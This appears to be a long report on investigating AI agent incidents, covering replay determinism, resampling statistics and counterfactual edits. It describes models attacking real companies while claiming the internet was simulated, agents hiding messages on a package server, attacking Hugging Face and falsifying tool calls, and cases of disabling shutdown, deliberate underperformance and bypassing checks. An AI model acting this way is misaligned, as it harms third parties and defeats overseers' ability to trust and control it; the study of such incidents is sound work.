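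The guarantees of existing systems also hold in fewer cases than their names suggest. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. Nearly every configuration passed every test on a Llama model, but all four configurations produced mismatched scores in every category of test on a small Gemma model. Their own system, Vosti, passed all 5,488 comparisons, but it runs on one GPU and does not yet support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest models. Agreement is harder still across different chips. *EigenAI* (2026) reports no differences in 10,000 runs on two H100 machines, while an older A100 gave scores that differed by about one part in ten million.

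During the incident, the model wrote its text one token at a time. An investigator who restarts the run at step 30 feeds in the whole history at once, which is faster but can use different arithmetic. When Qin and colleagues compared the two methods on the Llama model with vLLM's default settings, only 53 of 384 scores matched. Most such differences are too small to change a token, but restarting a run in the middle still adds noise.

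The slowdown from deterministic inference matters little to an investigator, who is re-running one agent rather than serving millions of customers. But deterministic inference only makes runs match if they all use the same deterministic set-up. If the provider used ordinary kernels on the night of the deletion, switching to batch-invariant ones (or to 32-bit arithmetic) afterwards gives fifty identical re-runs that may all differ from the original. To repeat the original arithmetic, the investigator would need to recreate the batches, which depended on other customers' traffic. The provider therefore has to accept the slowdown in advance, without knowing which requests will turn into incidents.

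### What an exact replay proves

An exact replay aims to reproduce the original output token by token. A match is strong evidence that the recorded model version, input and settings produce the recorded text. An edited chain of thought or an undisclosed change of model would almost certainly cause a mismatch.

Without deterministic inference, the token-by-token check in *DiFR* provides weaker evidence of the same kind. In its experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched when the seed was the same, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible candidates. The method works because the record supplies the context at every position, so one mismatch can't affect later tokens. In a free re-run, if each token independently had a 98% chance of matching, only about 13% of 100-token passages would match completely.

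Neither method exposes a falsified tool result any better than a hash does, because tool results enter as input.

An exact replay also doesn't explain the action, because it gives the investigator no new behaviour to study. The agent would delete the records at step 44 again, and all three explanations would remain possible: the confused machine names, the planted comment and the knowing shortcut. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on what it calls "model forensics", says the field's core difficulty is that many motives are compatible with the same behaviour.

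Determinism helps with experiments. If the investigator removes the planted comment and the agent behaves differently, the edit must have caused the change, because nothing else varied. But if the agent was already close to choosing differently, an irrelevant edit, such as an extra blank line, might have had the same effect. The investigator can't rule this out with a single pair of runs.

### Counting outcomes instead

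In resampling, the investigator restarts the model many times from a chosen point, with fresh randomness, and counts how often a behaviour occurs instead of trying to reproduce the original run. This can show that the original was atypical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model eventually stopped attacking a real company, but it stopped in only 5.5% of resamples. Yuan and colleagues recommend the same approach for benchmarks, with results from many random runs reported with error bars.

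Suppose the agent deletes live records in 9 of 50 continuations from step 30. The observed rate is 18%, but another fifty runs might easily give 6 or 13 deletions. The Wilson interval is a standard way to express this uncertainty. For an observed rate p in n runs, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

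With p = 0.18 and n = 50, the interval runs from about 10% to 31%. Quadrupling the number of runs roughly halves the width, so 36 deletions in 200 runs would give 13% to 24%. The simpler textbook formula, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, fails for rare events. If the agent deleted nothing in 100 runs, the formula would give a true rate of exactly zero, with no uncertainty.

Seeing no deletions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. An agent that gets into this situation a thousand times a month could therefore delete about thirty databases a month. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 runs without a deletion.

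Comparisons are easier when the effect is large. For the earlier counts of 38 deletions in 50 runs with the planted comment and 2 in 50 without it, the intervals are about 63% to 86% and 1% to 13%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. Chance could easily explain a difference of 14 deletions against 9. Grading errors also affect comparisons less than absolute rates, since a grader that is too strict is usually too strict in both conditions. For this reason, Anthropic, which used language models to judge whether a continuation was harmful, places more confidence in differences between conditions than in the absolute rates.

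All these intervals describe the agent's behaviour from one starting point. Every continuation from step 30 shares the same 29 earlier steps, including any plans and mistakes in them. Anthropic notes, as a limit of its own resampling, that a model may misbehave partly because it is continuing misbehaviour already in the transcript. The 18% is therefore the chance that the agent deletes live records when continuing from this step 30, not the chance that it does so on an ordinary night. If only one run in a thousand reached a situation like step 30, the overall rate by that route would be about one in 5,600. Starting with a different customer's database, or from step 10 of the same run, could give a very different figure.

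Sampling from more steps helps, but fifty continuations from each of ten steps give less information than 500 independent observations. Anthropic notes that continuations sampled from the same action are highly correlated, so extra ones add little precision. A standard correction divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of continuations per step and ρ measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the 500 continuations carry about as much information as 20 independent ones. The investigator would learn more from ten continuations at each of fifty steps.

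### Supplying the tool results

A continuation from step 30 soon makes a tool call that needs a response. The investigator can supply one using recorded results, a rebuilt environment or a language model that imitates the tools.

The software described in *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) saves every model call and tool call, then returns the recorded answers in order, so the third call to a tool gets the third recorded answer. It reproduced six small incidents, including the deletion of a production file, identically 20 times over. A full replay makes no model calls, so it tests the surrounding software but provides no new evidence about the model. It halts if a component makes more or fewer calls than in the original run, but it can miss a change in the order of calls. Recorded answers are also unreliable for tools that depend on a clock or a database, because the right answer depends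 on more than the call.

A live model soon departs from the recorded actions, and the recorded results then no longer match what it does. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted coding agents about a third of the way through their tasks, using the same model at temperature zero. One model followed the recorded actions for an average of 27% of the remaining steps before first departing from them, and another for 74%. Recorded results are therefore adequate for questions about the next action, such as whether the agent issues the delete command at step 44, but poor for most questions about later events.

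A rebuilt environment can respond to new actions. Gonuguntla started a fresh container for each run and re-executed all the recorded commands up to the restart. Of 11,702 commands, 99.99% gave the same return code as before. Return codes show only whether a command succeeded, so matching them is a looser check than comparing the full results. The test also used self-contained programming tasks, which are about the easiest to rebuild. The deletion agent's database could be restored in a similar way, but its ticket system could not be if an outside company runs it.

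For services that nobody can copy, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests letting a language model invent the replies, as Anthropic did when it continued its incidents for several turns. The model can answer any call, but its answers may be wrong. In a test by *Gecko* (2026), an automated judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs when the tools were real and 91.3% when a model simulated them. It recognised 87.5% of failed runs in both cases. *Firefly* (2026) first searches a store of real results. It lets the model write a new answer only when a call differs from a stored one in a minor detail, and returns an error when nothing similar exists. About 79% of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones.

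An average of that sort offers little reassurance if the one invented reply is the one that matters. When asked to list the company's machines, an imitating model might label db-main-2 "production". The agent would then leave it alone, and the re-run would lack the confusion it was meant to test. Imitation is riskiest when the question is whether the agent believed its surroundings were real, because any inconsistency in the replies gives the agent a reason to think the surroundings are fake.

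The investigator can combine the three methods, using recorded results up to the restart, restored files and databases after it, and imitation only for what is left. Any combination needs a control, which is a batch of runs with nothing edited. Gonuguntla paired every experimental run with a control for this purpose. If the unedited deletion agent leaves the live database alone in all fifty control runs, either the reconstruction has lost something important or the original was a rare event. Zero deletions in fifty runs is still consistent with a deletion rate of nearly 6%.

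## Testing causes by editing the record and sampling again

A counterfactual edit changes the transcript to test a possible cause, such as removing the planted comment before restarting the deletion agent. Anthropic made many such edits for its September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's staff chose the questions, ran the experiments and designed the graders, though METR had agreed to investigate the same incidents independently.

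### Four incidents and a hasty first account

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them.

- Claude Mythos 5 read a document that told the fictional company's staff to install a Python package that didn't exist. It registered the missing name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and uploaded malicious code. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them, a security vendor's scanner, leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.
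- An internal research model lost its target when the exercise machine shut down automatically. It decided that the internet it could reach was a sealed replica, attacked machines at neighbouring addresses, broke into one, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In the most aggressive run it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
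- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, but the command didn't work, and along the way it broke into a third party's machine.

Anthropic found the Opus 4.6 case last and examined it only lightly, so the experiments below concern the other three.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had already described those three incidents on 30 July, one week after the company began reviewing transcripts. Anthropic called them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". According to the report, Mythos 5 believed the package registry was part of the simulation. Anthropic also saw grounds for cautious optimism in the internal research model, the most recent of the three, because it had stopped by itself once it realised its target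 was real.

The July account reports that, early in the transcripts, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then argued that this was not the real internet, because it didn't recognise the certificate authorities (which were genuine) and the system clock showed 2026. Anthropic had no experiments in July to test whether the model believed this, and largely took the model's word. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based solely on what the model said it believed.

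### Reading the reasoning, then asking about it

The September work also began with the written reasoning. At action 81, Mythos 5 noted that the bot protection on PyPI's sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet". One action later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. Across the run, the reasoning treated 72% of tool outputs as part of the simulation and passed over the question for another 27%. It clearly identified an output as a sign of the real internet in only three cases, about 1%. (Three cases would be far less than 1% of the run's 1,881 actions, so the percentage presumably refers to a subset.)

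To test whether the model could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each tool output to a fresh copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript, and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be real.

Anthropic attributes the gap to bias from the model's context, but two differences in the setup explain some of it. The fresh copies had not read the prompt, which falsely said there was no internet access and would have led any reader to lean towards thinking this was a simulation. They were also asked directly, whereas the original model raised the subject only of its own accord. It would have been fairer to show the fresh copies the original prompt with each output. Still, the false prompt doesn't easily explain why the model kept interpreting one sign after another the same way for well over a thousand actions.

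The text a model writes can also mislead whoever grades the transcript. Anthropic ran one of its monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards for sabotage and recklessness, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it saw the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. Any investigator who uses language models as graders can make the same check by grading everything twice, with and without the reasoning.

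The investigator can also cut the transcript at some point, insert a message from a human and sample the model's answer. In the deletion case, the message might ask just before step 44 whether db-main-2 is a live machine. Anthropic did this at many points in the Mythos 5 run, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility peaked at about 88% shortly after the model committed to uploading the package. It fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400, although the model had by then seen far more evidence that the systems were real.

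This looks like a belief that grew stronger as the model went on, but the curve also jumps where the scaffold condensed the conversation to save space. After the second condensation, near action 1,690, admissions rose from almost zero to about 40%. The model's answer seems to depend partly on what the summary happened to keep.

The answers also depend on how the question is asked. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers when asked normally and in 27% when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. When it acknowledged some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the acknowledgement in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then called that figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

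Opus 4.7 changed its answer more readily. Asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system, it said yes in 75% of samples. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model conceded every time that it did not. This follow-up was leading, so the concession shows that the model could work out the right answer when pushed, but not that it knew the answer during the attack.

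### Changing the evidence

Investigators can rely less on a model's self-reports if they change what the model sees and count what it does. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example, in which parameter names misled Gemma-3-27B. The model read a short piece of code containing a random-number function with two parameters named "max" and "min", and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. With the parameters renamed "a" and "b" and the arithmetic unchanged, it gave the wrong range in 1 of 30.

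Anthropic applied the method to Mythos 5 at two points. At action 58, the model was exploring the infrastructure it could reach and had not yet done anything harmful. At action 67, it was about to commit to the malicious package. At each point, Anthropic altered or added a tool output to make the environment look more real or more fake, for instance with different certificate details, and then let the model continue for five turns.

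The edits changed what the model wrote but barely changed what it did. At action 67, the share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88% when the evidence looked real. Regardless of the evidence, it took actions outside its permitted environment in about 45% of continuations from action 67 and in 74% to 89% from action 58. In one continuation, it wrote that this looked like the real index "or a very complete simulation" and proceeded anyway.

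This result weakened the July account the most. If the model had attacked real systems only because it believed they were fake, evidence that they were real should have deterred it.

The model did hold back when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic added a line to a tool output stating that the machine was a live host on the public internet and not an emulated service. Uploads by the original route fell to 0%, although in 22% of continuations the model looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. However, the model may have taken the line as a warning from the organisers, because ordinary network software doesn't report that a host is not part of an exercise.

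A further experiment tested whether the model kept going mainly because it had already started. Anthropic inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope:

| Model turns between the reminder and the next action | Share of re-runs that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which a few turns of the model's own activity can override an instruction. That may be right, but the design can't distinguish momentum from an artefact of the editing. If the turns after the reminder were copied unchanged from the original transcript, as the description suggests, the model was reading a history in which it had received an instruction and ignored it three times in a row. The model would rarely have produced that history if it had actually received the reminder.

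The same problem arises when an investigator edits an early step but restarts at a later one. Suppose the investigator deletes the planted comment from the ticket at step 30 but restarts the deletion agent at step 44. The agent had read the comment before it produced the reasoning at steps 31 to 43, so that reasoning may still refer to it. Restarting directly after the edit avoids this, but the investigator must then sample more steps and supply more tool results.

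Opus 4.7 responded much more to statements about permission than to evidence that the company was real. In the unedited re-runs, the model acted against the real company's site in about 69% of cases. Adding a domain record showing that the business was years old left the rate at about 67%, unsurprisingly, since the model had already written that the site was real. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut the rate to about 23%, nearly all of it harmless reading of pages or data, and a firmer note in the user's turn cut it to zero. The percentages are consistent with 48 re-runs per condition, and if that number is right, the banner's effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

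Mythos 5 responded weakly to evidence that its target was real, while Opus 4.7 responded strongly to evidence that it lacked permission. The two models had done similar things, so a list of their actions would not have revealed that their reasons appear to differ. A fix for one might therefore do nothing for the other.

### A stop that may have been luck

In July, Anthropic treated the internal research model's decision to stop as the behaviour it most wanted to see. In September, Anthropic restarted the model from that point and let it take up to ten actions. The model stopped in only 5.5% of the re-runs.

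How long the model would carry on depends on whether each chance to stop is independent of the last. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would more likely than not stop within 130 actions. If the outcomes are closely correlated, a model that carries on once might carry on indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

Edits showed that the rare stops did depend on the evidence. When Anthropic replaced the real company's name with a fictitious one, or made other identifying details look fake, no re-run stopped. It also tried prefilling, which means writing the first words of the model's reasoning and letting it continue. A prefill stating that the internet was simulated led to no stops, and one stating that it was real led to stops every time. A neutral prefill raised the rate from 5.5% to 14%, which suggests that interrupting the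 reasoning may have some effect by itself, so the fair comparison for the 100% is the 14%.

Another edit suggests that the design of the exercise was a cause. Anthropic changed the instructions to let the model end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made it impossible. When re-run from the point where it discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When re-run from the later point where it was debating whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in 40% of re-runs. The edit both allowed the model to stop and ruled out a penalty, so it can't show which of the two mattered. Either change would be much easier than retraining the model.

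### Looking for doubts in the activations

Anthropic also used two tools to look for doubts that the models hadn't put into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the NLA's description contained a sign that the environment was real, while the nearby text contained no such sign. The template lens picked up words of uncertainty such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves because NLAs can invent things. The 19% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the NLA's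 descriptions would contain signs of a real environment during an exercise that was in fact simulated.

A test on the internal research model did include such a comparison. Anthropic asked the model 300 times whether it would go ahead if it knew for certain that its target was real. It answered no 225 times, but in 210 of those cases it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated or by narrowing its plans. The NLA gave stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210 (under 5%), and no reliable signs in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. The contradiction between the model's answer and its next move is better evidence, and seeing it doesn't require access to the activations.

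Karvonen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, give a further reason for caution. They showed an AI predictor a transcript and a proposed edit and asked whether the edit would change the model's behaviour. None of three activation-reading tools, including NLAs, made the predictor more accurate. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Where an edit did change the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the claims.

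The two main models in that test had 8 and 27 billion parameters, and most of the prompts were ordinary chats, so the result may not carry over to Mythos 5. Anthropic was also looking for hidden doubts, which is a different task from predicting the effect of an edit. But an investigator who wants to know what caused an action, and who can make the edit and count the results, gains little from a tool that predicts those results less reliably. Anthropic places most trust in written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This position is slightly odd after the July account, though it fairly reflects how immature the alternatives are.

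### Rebuilding the scenario

All these experiments start from a transcript in which the model has already gone wrong or is about to. To test whether models would also go wrong when starting from the beginning, Anthropic rebuilt the exercise inside its auditing software, in which an automated auditor builds the scenario around the model being tested. The only solution was outside the stated scope, on a realistic simulated internet. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

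Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic gives the sample as 150 runs, apparently for each model. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 but no better than the earlier Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Anthropic warns against using these figures to rank the models precisely. It also says the absolute rates are probably too high, because the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

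A more serious difficulty is that the model treated something as fake in every harmful run, and this time it was right. In 76% of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in its reasoning. In the other 24%, it accepted the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors.

The statement "this is a simulation" was false during the incident, and most of the evidence contradicted it, but it is true in the replication. A model that correctly recognises the simulation and plays along will therefore produce much the same transcript as a model that would tell itself the same thing on the real internet. Anthropic acknowledges that models can recognise its scenes as simulated, for instance because messages from supposed humans read as if a language model had written them.

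In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a set of case studies from earlier in 2026, Aditya and Gerson distinguish simulation awareness from evaluation awareness. A model with simulation awareness notices that its surroundings seem artificial, while one with evaluation awareness also works out what the test is for and adjusts its behaviour to suit. Aditya and Gerson consider simulation awareness less of a problem, because a model that doesn't know what the testers are measuring can't easily game the result. One way to tell the two apart is to compare runs that mention a test with runs that don't. Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically in both.

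Mythos 5's replication fails that comparison badly, because severe harm occurred only when the model called something fake. This could mean that the belief made the model willing to act, or that the model adopted the belief because it was going to act anyway. The edits at actions 58 and 67 point towards the second reading for the original incident, since changing the evidence there changed the model's statement but not its actions. Nobody ran those edits on the replication. Runs in which the model doesn't mention being tested don't settle the matter either. In a post on its alignment research blog about a different set of audits, Anthropic said that choosing transcripts without such remarks was far from enough to rule out subtler forms of awareness.

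The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) met the same problem when it investigated another Mythos 5 incident, which occurred during its own tests in July. The model had internet access by design in those tests, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues placed a range of models in settings that recreated the incident and also built a fully simulated evaluation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026). They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, partly because some models also say they are in a simulation during ordinary deployment.

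That seems a sensible default, since a model that excuses harm in this way may eventually be wrong about where it is. But it leaves open how far to discount an 82% rate obtained in an artificial setting. Restarting from the original transcript reduces the problem, because everything before the restart really happened and only the continuation can look fake. In the deletion case, that is a reason to start from step 30, with the real tickets in context, rather than invent a new company and tickets.

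### When alarming behaviour has an innocent cause

Researchers in model forensics use the same methods outside the large developers' incident reports. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* separates misalignment, where a system knew that an action went against the user's intent and did it anyway, from a mistake, where it caused harm without realising. The essay lists ten cases of alarming behaviour for which closer study turned up a more benign explanation. Among them:

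- Claude Opus 4.5 made up web search results when the real ones contained planted defamatory claims about Anthropic. It had taken them for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore.
- Models working on maths problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped doing so once the prompt made clear that the instruction to allow shutdown took priority.
- DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a maths test. It had often read a document about the consequences of scoring too well as an instruction to underperform.
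- Kimi K2 Thinking, asked to improve a prompt, copied the test answers into it. It stopped when the software made it write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this.

Some of these explanations are less comforting than others. The essay describes the last one as poor judgement, but having to report on itself may also have made Kimi behave as if someone were watching.

Anthropic's investigation, by contrast, began with a benign explanation, and experiments then pointed to a less benign one. Mythos 5 also fits neither of the essay's two categories well. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, but the model had repeatedly encountered contrary evidence and explained it away.

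In *Model Incrimination* (2026), the research paper behind the essay, the investigators read the chain of thought to collect possible explanations, then change the environment to test them. Since nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, they accept an explanation only when independent experiments agree.

In its case on Kimi K2 Thinking, a user asks the model to add an automatic type check to a code library and commit a small file. The library already contains many type errors, so the check blocks the commit. The model can either fix the errors or bypass the check, though the prompt forbids bypassing it. The model bypassed the check in 13% of runs, remarking on how much work it would take to fix the errors.

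The rate fell steadily as the number of errors fell, as expected if Kimi was avoiding effort. When asked about the situation in the third person, Kimi never advised others to leave the errors alone, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood the request. Both results support laziness over confusion.

The researchers next tested whether Kimi knew that the user would object to the shortcut. If it did, it might try to hide the shortcut from a reviewer, so they let it choose between a narrow review that would miss the shortcut and a broad one that would catch it. Kimi was no more likely to choose the narrow review after cheating than after honest work. The researchers found no substantial evidence of misalignment, but didn't claim to have ruled it out. Kimi might have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or cheated knowingly without bothering to hide it.

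A counterfactual edit can go wrong by removing only part of the suspected cause or by accidentally changing something else. Causes can also interact. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors for a company whose files showed that its main client used its product to monitor ethnic minorities in Myanmar. The model disclosed the problem to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethically troubling content cut this to 35%, and removing several suspected causes together cut it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect by itself but lowered the rate once some of the other causes were removed.

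An investigator who tests one cause at a time could wrongly rule out a cause that matters. In the deletion case, if the planted comment and the confusing machine name were each enough to cause the deletion, removing only the comment would make no difference. Testing all four combinations of comment and name would catch this. With ten suspected causes there would be 1,024 combinations, and the investigator would have to choose which to test.

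### What each experiment requires

Most of this work needs no access to activations or weights. Aditya and Gerson used only black-box methods throughout. After an incident, the requirements are:

| Experiment | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Read the reasoning, and grade with and without it | Full transcript, including the raw chain of thought |
| Show tool outputs to fresh copies | Transcript; sampling from the incident's model version |
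| Interrupt with a question | The same, with restarts from any point |
| Edit messages or tool outputs and resample | The same, plus a source of tool results |
| Prefill the reasoning | The same, plus permission to write into the model's reasoning |
| Rebuild the scenario | Sampling, auditing software and details of the original environment |
| Apply NLAs or the template lens | Activations, and tools prepared for that model |
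| Compare different versions of the training | Training data, saved checkpoints and the means to train |

Anthropic also replayed the Mythos 5 transcript from action 67 with several of its models. Mythos 5 declined to take the next harmful step in about 23% of samples, while Opus 5 declined in every sample. An outsider who had the transcript but could sample only from Opus 5, the newer model, could have concluded that the incident was a fluke. The newer model is not always safer, though. Opus 5 almost never declined on the internal research model's transcript.

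Sampling cannot explain why Mythos 5 had this tendency, which is the question in the last row of the table. Anthropic searched its training records and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of the Mythos 5 training episodes it examined, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was fake, and in those episodes the website really was fake.

Anthropic then resumed training from a midway checkpoint with more exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, this version averaged about 2.8, against 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The company had left early versions of such exercises out of the final model's training, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy, and now considers that a mistake. An outside investigator with only the finished model's weights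 could not have run this comparison, which required the midway checkpoint, the training exercises and enough computing power to continue training.

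## Access on the developer's premises, with technical support

Raw chains of thought, unreleased models and training checkpoints rarely leave a developer's systems, so an investigator who needs them may have to go to the developer. With on-site access, the investigator works in the developer's building or on a computer the developer supplies, while the weights and records stay on the developer's servers. Staff answer questions and fetch data, and someone checks the investigator's notes and drafts before the investigator takes them away.

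In the deletion case, the provider might give the investigator a desk and an account for two weeks. An engineer would load the version of the model that ran that night, attach the scaffold and restore a copy of the database, which the affected company would have to bring. The investigator would then re-run the agent from step 30 with and without the planted comment, and count the deletions in each condition. These two counts are the main result. They contain no information about how the model works, so the provider should be able to clear them quickly. Quotations from the model's reasoning are harder to clear, but readers who want to judge the result themselves will want some.

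Incidents often raise questions that the designers of a remote interface didn't anticipate. For example, an investigator may find that a log stops mid-run and want to know whether the agent crashed, the logging failed or somebody stopped the job. On site, they can ask the engineer who runs the system, request another dataset the same afternoon and change their plans. They can also ask whether anyone was monitoring the agent at the time. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. GovAI, an AI governance research institute, makes a similar case for giving outside assessors employee-like access in its September 2026 proposal, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, and adds that developers can provide this access under stronger security controls.

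Investigators who work on the developer's machines also hold less that an attacker could steal. METR (2026) reported that an attacker got one of its agents to reveal a key to a model provider's API, then used stolen credentials for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. METR's staff didn't notice because they were used to heavy usage. The attacker used only publicly available models. A stolen key to an incident's transcripts or to an unreleased model would do much more harm.

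The drawback is that investigators lose access to the evidence when they leave. Wijk and colleagues finished their report on the OpenAI incident off the premises, and some of its footnotes describe the resulting gaps. They no longer knew which agent had written one of the passages they quoted, and they could not tell whether an agent had carried out a risky experiment it had agreed to.

### The attack on Hugging Face

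From 7 July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Some tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They discovered that they could leave messages for one another on the internal server that supplied their software packages, and that they could reach the internet through it. About 1,200 agents used the server as a message board. They soon worked out how to compute the flag for any task, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained that way. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran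 code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed it the next day.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

### Three visits totalling six days

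On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set which dates the investigation would cover and kept the right to redact the report. Work began that evening. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days.

| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Message-board entries | Tokens per minute | State of the findings |
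|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | 150,000, then 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | Kinds of message mapped; sophistication of the teamwork unclear |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | Joint projects reconstructed; falsified tool calls found |

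The message board was a set of folder names on the package server. Agents began their messages with "zz" so that they would appear first in the usual tool, which listed folders in reverse alphabetical order. Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had cut up to fit. When reassembled, the entries made up about 63,000 separate messages and 6,000 files. The server's store held another 18.8 million entries without the prefix. The investigators did not receive these entries, but examined them with an OpenAI researcher and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

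The selection of transcripts was a bigger problem. During the second visit, OpenAI explained that it had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of steps in the intrusion. Such a search finds agents that broke into something but can easily miss those that planned, recruited or built tools for others.

To estimate how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript they had. By the Wilson formula, that result is compatible with a true share of 7% to 45%. OpenAI then repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack, traced a quarter of them, and put the true share at roughly 30%.

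For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz". The resulting 1,196 transcripts (1,074 from HPIM and 122 from Sol) partly overlapped with the earlier set. The investigators drew another 100 messages, and this time found the exact action behind 93 and the probable author of six more. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their final set produced well over 95% of the board's relevant activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it, because many have gaps or end early. With a sample of only 100 messages, the intervals are about 95% to 99.8% for the first figure and 86% to 97% for the second.

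The wider data changed the findings considerably. Once the investigators knew who had written and read most of the messages, they could follow projects that had involved dozens or hundreds of agents. They also learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage of some project, was an agent and one of the main organisers. In about 7% of the transcripts, they found that agents had falsified some of their tool calls, which an early search for deception in 10 to 30 transcripts had missed. The investigators had already submitted a full report on 7 August, but that version, which was not published, did not mention the falsified calls.

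OpenAI's technical report states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Both accounts can be true if those logs differ from the transcripts that OpenAI handed over, but Wijk and colleagues regarded their transcripts as the real record. Neither report resolves the apparent conflict.

The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. Several said that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. One said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated messages from strangers as assignments. This was useful background, but the investigators could not test it because the models' training was outside their remit.

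Some gaps remained after the third visit. The period in scope began on 26 June, when an agent first gained administrator rights on the package server, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. OpenAI told them that replacing the server on that date had erased the earlier messages. But according to its own technical report, it had preserved the old server's storage, so some of those messages may still exist. There is a smaller doubt about whether the later messages are intact, because OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had again obtained administrator rights, which would have let them edit or delete entries. The investigators saw no successful deletions, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

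### The model they could not run

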